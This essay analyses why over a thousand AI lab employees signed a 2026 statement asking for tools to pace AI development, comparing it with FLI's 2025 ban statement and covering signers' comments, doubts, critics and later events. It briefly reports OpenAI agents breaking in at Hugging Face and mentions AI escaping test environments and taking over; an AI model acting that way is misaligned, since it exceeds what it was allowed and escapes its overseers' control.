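In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The rest worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The total had risen to more than 1,290 in Notebookcheck's report and 1,324 when the blogger Simon Willison wrote about the statement. Later signatories included Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

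The signers were still a small share of each company's staff. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the launch, figures Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on thezvi. The DeepMind figure is probably a little high, because some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that a far larger share of the best-known people had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on them.

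Many of the lab employees who signed work on safety. They include Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Other signers include Boaz Barak of OpenAI, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google, and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith also signed, and his comment links to his essay on restraining AI.

Some of the employees who signed in 2026 had earlier expressed doubts about stopping AI. In 2025 Nanda called a ban politically unrealistic, and Shah had argued that holding back frontier development could make it easier for a later AI to take over. But neither these doubts nor a signature in 2026 shows whether someone refused to sign FLI's statement in 2025.

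Dean Ball's case is clearer, because he publicly opposed the 2025 statement. He signed the new one in July 2026, when he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that he didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Ball thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China, which would avoid the global authority he had feared in 2025. In Mowshowitz's follow-up on thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball added that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

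None of this contradicts Ball's objections to FLI's statement. He may have signed the 2026 statement simply because its request was different, although he had also joined a company that endorsed it.

### How the two statements differ

| Feature | 2025 statement | 2026 pacing statement | Objection it answers, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A prohibition | An option to slow down later | A ban is premature or harmful |
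| Main requirement | Two conditions for lifting the ban | Tools for slowing down | The conditions are wrong or impossible to meet |
| Key term | Superintelligence | Automated AI development | Nobody can define superintelligence |
| Names | Public | Public or anonymous | Signing could hurt a career |
| Who could sign | Anyone | AI company employees | The campaign is hostile to the labs |
| Employers | No corporate leader at the three main labs had signed by November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Signing costs influence with lab leaders |

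The difference in what the two statements request probably matters most. A researcher who thinks AI will probably go well can reject a ban and still want the ability to slow AI development. Suppose a slowdown has a value of 5 if it turns out to be needed and −1 if it doesn't, and the researcher sees a 10% chance of needing one. Slowing down now is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. Building the tools and waiting to see whether a slowdown is needed is worth up to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, minus the effort of building them. With these invented numbers, the same researcher would refuse the 2025 statement and sign the 2026 one without changing their mind.

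This assumes that governments would use the tools only when necessary. If they also slowed AI down in half the cases where it wasn't necessary, the value would drop from 0.5 to 0.05. So a person's view of the tools depends heavily on how much they trust whoever would control them.

Nanda's explanation for signing fits this reasoning. He said that coordinating a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good". An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because the signers wanted the government to do something that labs can't do on their own. This is the most direct evidence that the wording won over someone who had disliked earlier letters, although viemccoy didn't name FLI's statement.

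Asking for tools also let the organisers avoid the argument over when a ban should end. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of AI development. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wanted a consortium of scientists, engineers and publicly accountable officials to decide on safeguards. Both could sign because the text leaves open who would order a slowdown, how long it would last and what would end it. Governments would have to answer these questions before using the tools, so the statement only postpones the disagreement.

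The new statement doesn't mention superintelligence, so signers didn't have to accept the Future of Life Institute's definition of it. Its own term, "automated AI development", is hardly more precise. The statement sets no threshold for automation, and the work was already partly automated. Axios reported that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Lauren Deason of Meta signed, but commented that people would need much more clarity about what it means to pace the frontier. Vagueness does less harm here than in a ban, because a request to develop tools doesn't make anyone's current work illegal.

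Anonymity helped, but it can't explain most of the increase, since 867 people signed by name and 267 signed anonymously. The anonymous comments were also no more alarming than the named ones. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do" under her own name. Anonymous signatures also do less to create common knowledge, because colleagues learn that somebody at their company agrees but not who.

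Limiting the list to employees removed another reason to hesitate, since nobody had to appear beside campaigners who talked about taking the future back from Big Tech, or choose one of Tegmark's two camps. Employees could also see at once how many colleagues agreed with them, which Tegmark had hoped to arrange by email. Some signers shared FLI's aim. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at the American and Chinese labs could all see that the others wanted to slow down.

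### Signing with the company's approval

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were agreeing with management. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The signature counts fit the idea that company endorsement mattered. In 2025, Google DeepMind had one more signatory than OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI had far more than Google, and only OpenAI had endorsed the new statement. But the 2025 numbers were very small, and OpenAI's staff had a more immediate reason for concern because that month's security incident happened at their own company.

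Employees also signed at Meta, where the chief executive was openly unsympathetic. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg described rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Still, only 62 Meta employees had signed by the end of the first day, and Zhao's seniority may have given the others some protection.

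Employer support made it possible for an employee to sign the 2026 statement to please a manager, so each signature is weaker evidence of independent conviction than one from 2025, when signing meant opposing the company's plans. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, rejected that kind of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere. He was probably right about the people he knew, but he could hardly have known the motives of a thousand signers.

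### The doubts that remained

Signers left 70 comments on the first day, and several of them worried about the tools they were requesting.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right focus. Achiam hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, gave what he called a conflicted endorsement because he feared regulatory capture, where companies bend rules to their own advantage, and distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks and hold back innovation.

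Brandon Houghton of OpenAI argued that if governments regulate only publicly released models, companies may keep their most advanced systems for private use, where independent researchers can't examine them and only a few people benefit. The OpenAI employee who declined to sign in 2025 had feared similar secrecy. Houghton proposed oversight that also covers private development and protects sensitive data. This would require inspections, and other people worry about who would run them.

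Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, one of those people, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown or pause "concentrate power" in a few hands and leave everyone worse off. Drago signed because they thought mechanisms invented during a crisis would probably be bad, and they wanted people to start early on a design that doesn't let one actor "own the future". Danny Sawyer of Google also thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but reasoned that if governments were going to try it anyway, they should plan it first.

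People had raised largely the same objections to a ban. These objections kept Ball from supporting the 2025 statement, but Drago and Sawyer still signed a request for preparation. Somebody who fears a badly designed slowdown may even have a stronger reason to sign, because without preparation a slowdown could be improvised.

Other signers wanted to go much further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Drake Thomas of Anthropic roughly estimated a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse.

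*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and concluded that "they don't want a pause". That may describe most of them, but the comments range from Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, to Clyde and Carroll. So we can't tell from this list how many lab employees would support a ban, or from FLI's list how many would support something milder.

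### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

A lot happened in the nine months between the two statements, so the change in wording may not be the only reason many lab employees signed the second one.

AI had become much more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in a comment that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and wrote no code himself. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on measuring AI capabilities for three years, said the recent pace had still shocked him. In June, Anthropic had also become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

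A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The organisers also worked closely with the labs. OpenAI contributed to the wording, and the organisers dealt with at least some signers individually. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon signed under his real name, but said the organisers thought it would be cooler to list him as roon. FLI's organisers had also circulated the 2025 statement privately, but without the leading labs' support.

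Any of these changes could have persuaded people who would have refused the same statement in October 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of the lab employees on FLI's list as of August 2026, which would have helped to separate the causes. If hundreds more had signed the call for a ban after the summer's events, alarm about AI would look like the main reason for the change, whereas the differences between the two statements would look more important if the number had stayed near fifteen.

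Nanda guessed that at most about 50 lab employees would publicly ask every company to stop. The 2026 statement drew more than a thousand signatures, but it didn't ask for that, so it doesn't disprove the guess. It did give outsiders a clear message that many safety staff supported, which Nanda had doubted would be possible with a call to stop.

### Could the companies just stop?

Critics outside the labs had other complaints. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote about the chief executives who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web also reported suspicions that the big labs wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

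Sinofsky's point is much stronger against Amodei than against an ordinary engineer, because Amodei can slow Anthropic down and an engineer can mostly only argue or leave. The signers answer that a company slowing down alone would fall behind its competitors. Signers at both Google and OpenAI noted that competition law limits what rivals can arrange together, which makes an agreement between companies legally awkward. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested an industry body with a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which companies could use to share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent tests and coordinate delays.

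Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that the labs were trapped. In comments quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving said that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing capabilities research at that point, because the situation was very dangerous and each lab that stopped would make it easier for the others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree yet, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving's argument depends on the size of the danger, because if continuing is likely enough to kill you, it makes sense to stop even if your rivals don't.

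The other common objection concerned China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. O'Callahan replied that the Chinese government has just as much interest in controlling AI, and that difficult negotiations are better than giving up. He added that leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so outsiders would notice if the releases stopped. Public releases are a weaker check than he suggested, because a company can keep releasing models while training a better one in private. O'Callahan also thought both sides would need verification.

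### Was the text too soft?

Nate Soares wasn't eligible to sign because he runs a nonprofit, but he reviewed the statement clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it badly understated the danger.

Soares objected to the statement's opening sentence, which says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement about better commutes. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which assumes that AI is basically good and only needs a little care.

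Soares thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of models escaping their test environments, while signers could privately take it to mean the end of humanity. He doubted that security measures or stronger oversight would achieve much once AI began improving itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

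Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but would not have used it in the statement, because many people would have refused to sign if it said "stop". He thought the statement was deliberately ambiguous about risks, and rightly so, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. He also defended the word "pace", which avoids the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". Soares thought the reference to existing work on monitoring models looked like an attempt to pretend that the labs had things under control, while Mowshowitz saw it as a way to interest the White House by building on a policy it already had.

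Thomas signed the statement but shared some of Soares's complaints. He didn't like the phrase about AI's potential either, and thought avoiding catastrophe was a much more pressing reason to slow down. But he thought the text was close to the best that such a broad group could agree on.

Mowshowitz is probably right about the effect on signatures. Ball and viemccoy both support slowing down in some circumstances, and viemccoy explicitly opposed stopping. Soares instead questioned whether people outside the labs would understand how frightened some of the signers were. He has a point, because an official who read only the statement would not learn that one signer put the chance of something like extinction at 40%. The comments partly make up for this, but only for officials who read them. Soares still called the statement progress and thanked the people who had coordinated it.

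### What followed

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development. He told them that top scientists at their companies had called for "a pause button" and asked them to press it. The signers had wanted the means to slow down later, so Sanders was using their names to support a demand many of them rejected. Researchers who worry that a signature will lend support to policies they oppose can now point to this example from the milder of the two statements.

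On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to "immediately establish" a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The July signers had addressed the federal government rather than the labs. Schulman had also wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms without waiting for the government.

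Jacob Coxon signed in July while working at Anthropic and announced his resignation about six weeks later, so signing evidently didn't settle whether he could stay. There is no sign that the statement played any part in OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and it would be odd for OpenAI to punish people for signing something it had endorsed.

The July signers had asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. In November, one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, offered such a tool directly to the other companies, suggesting perplexity as a basis for common limits on AI models.
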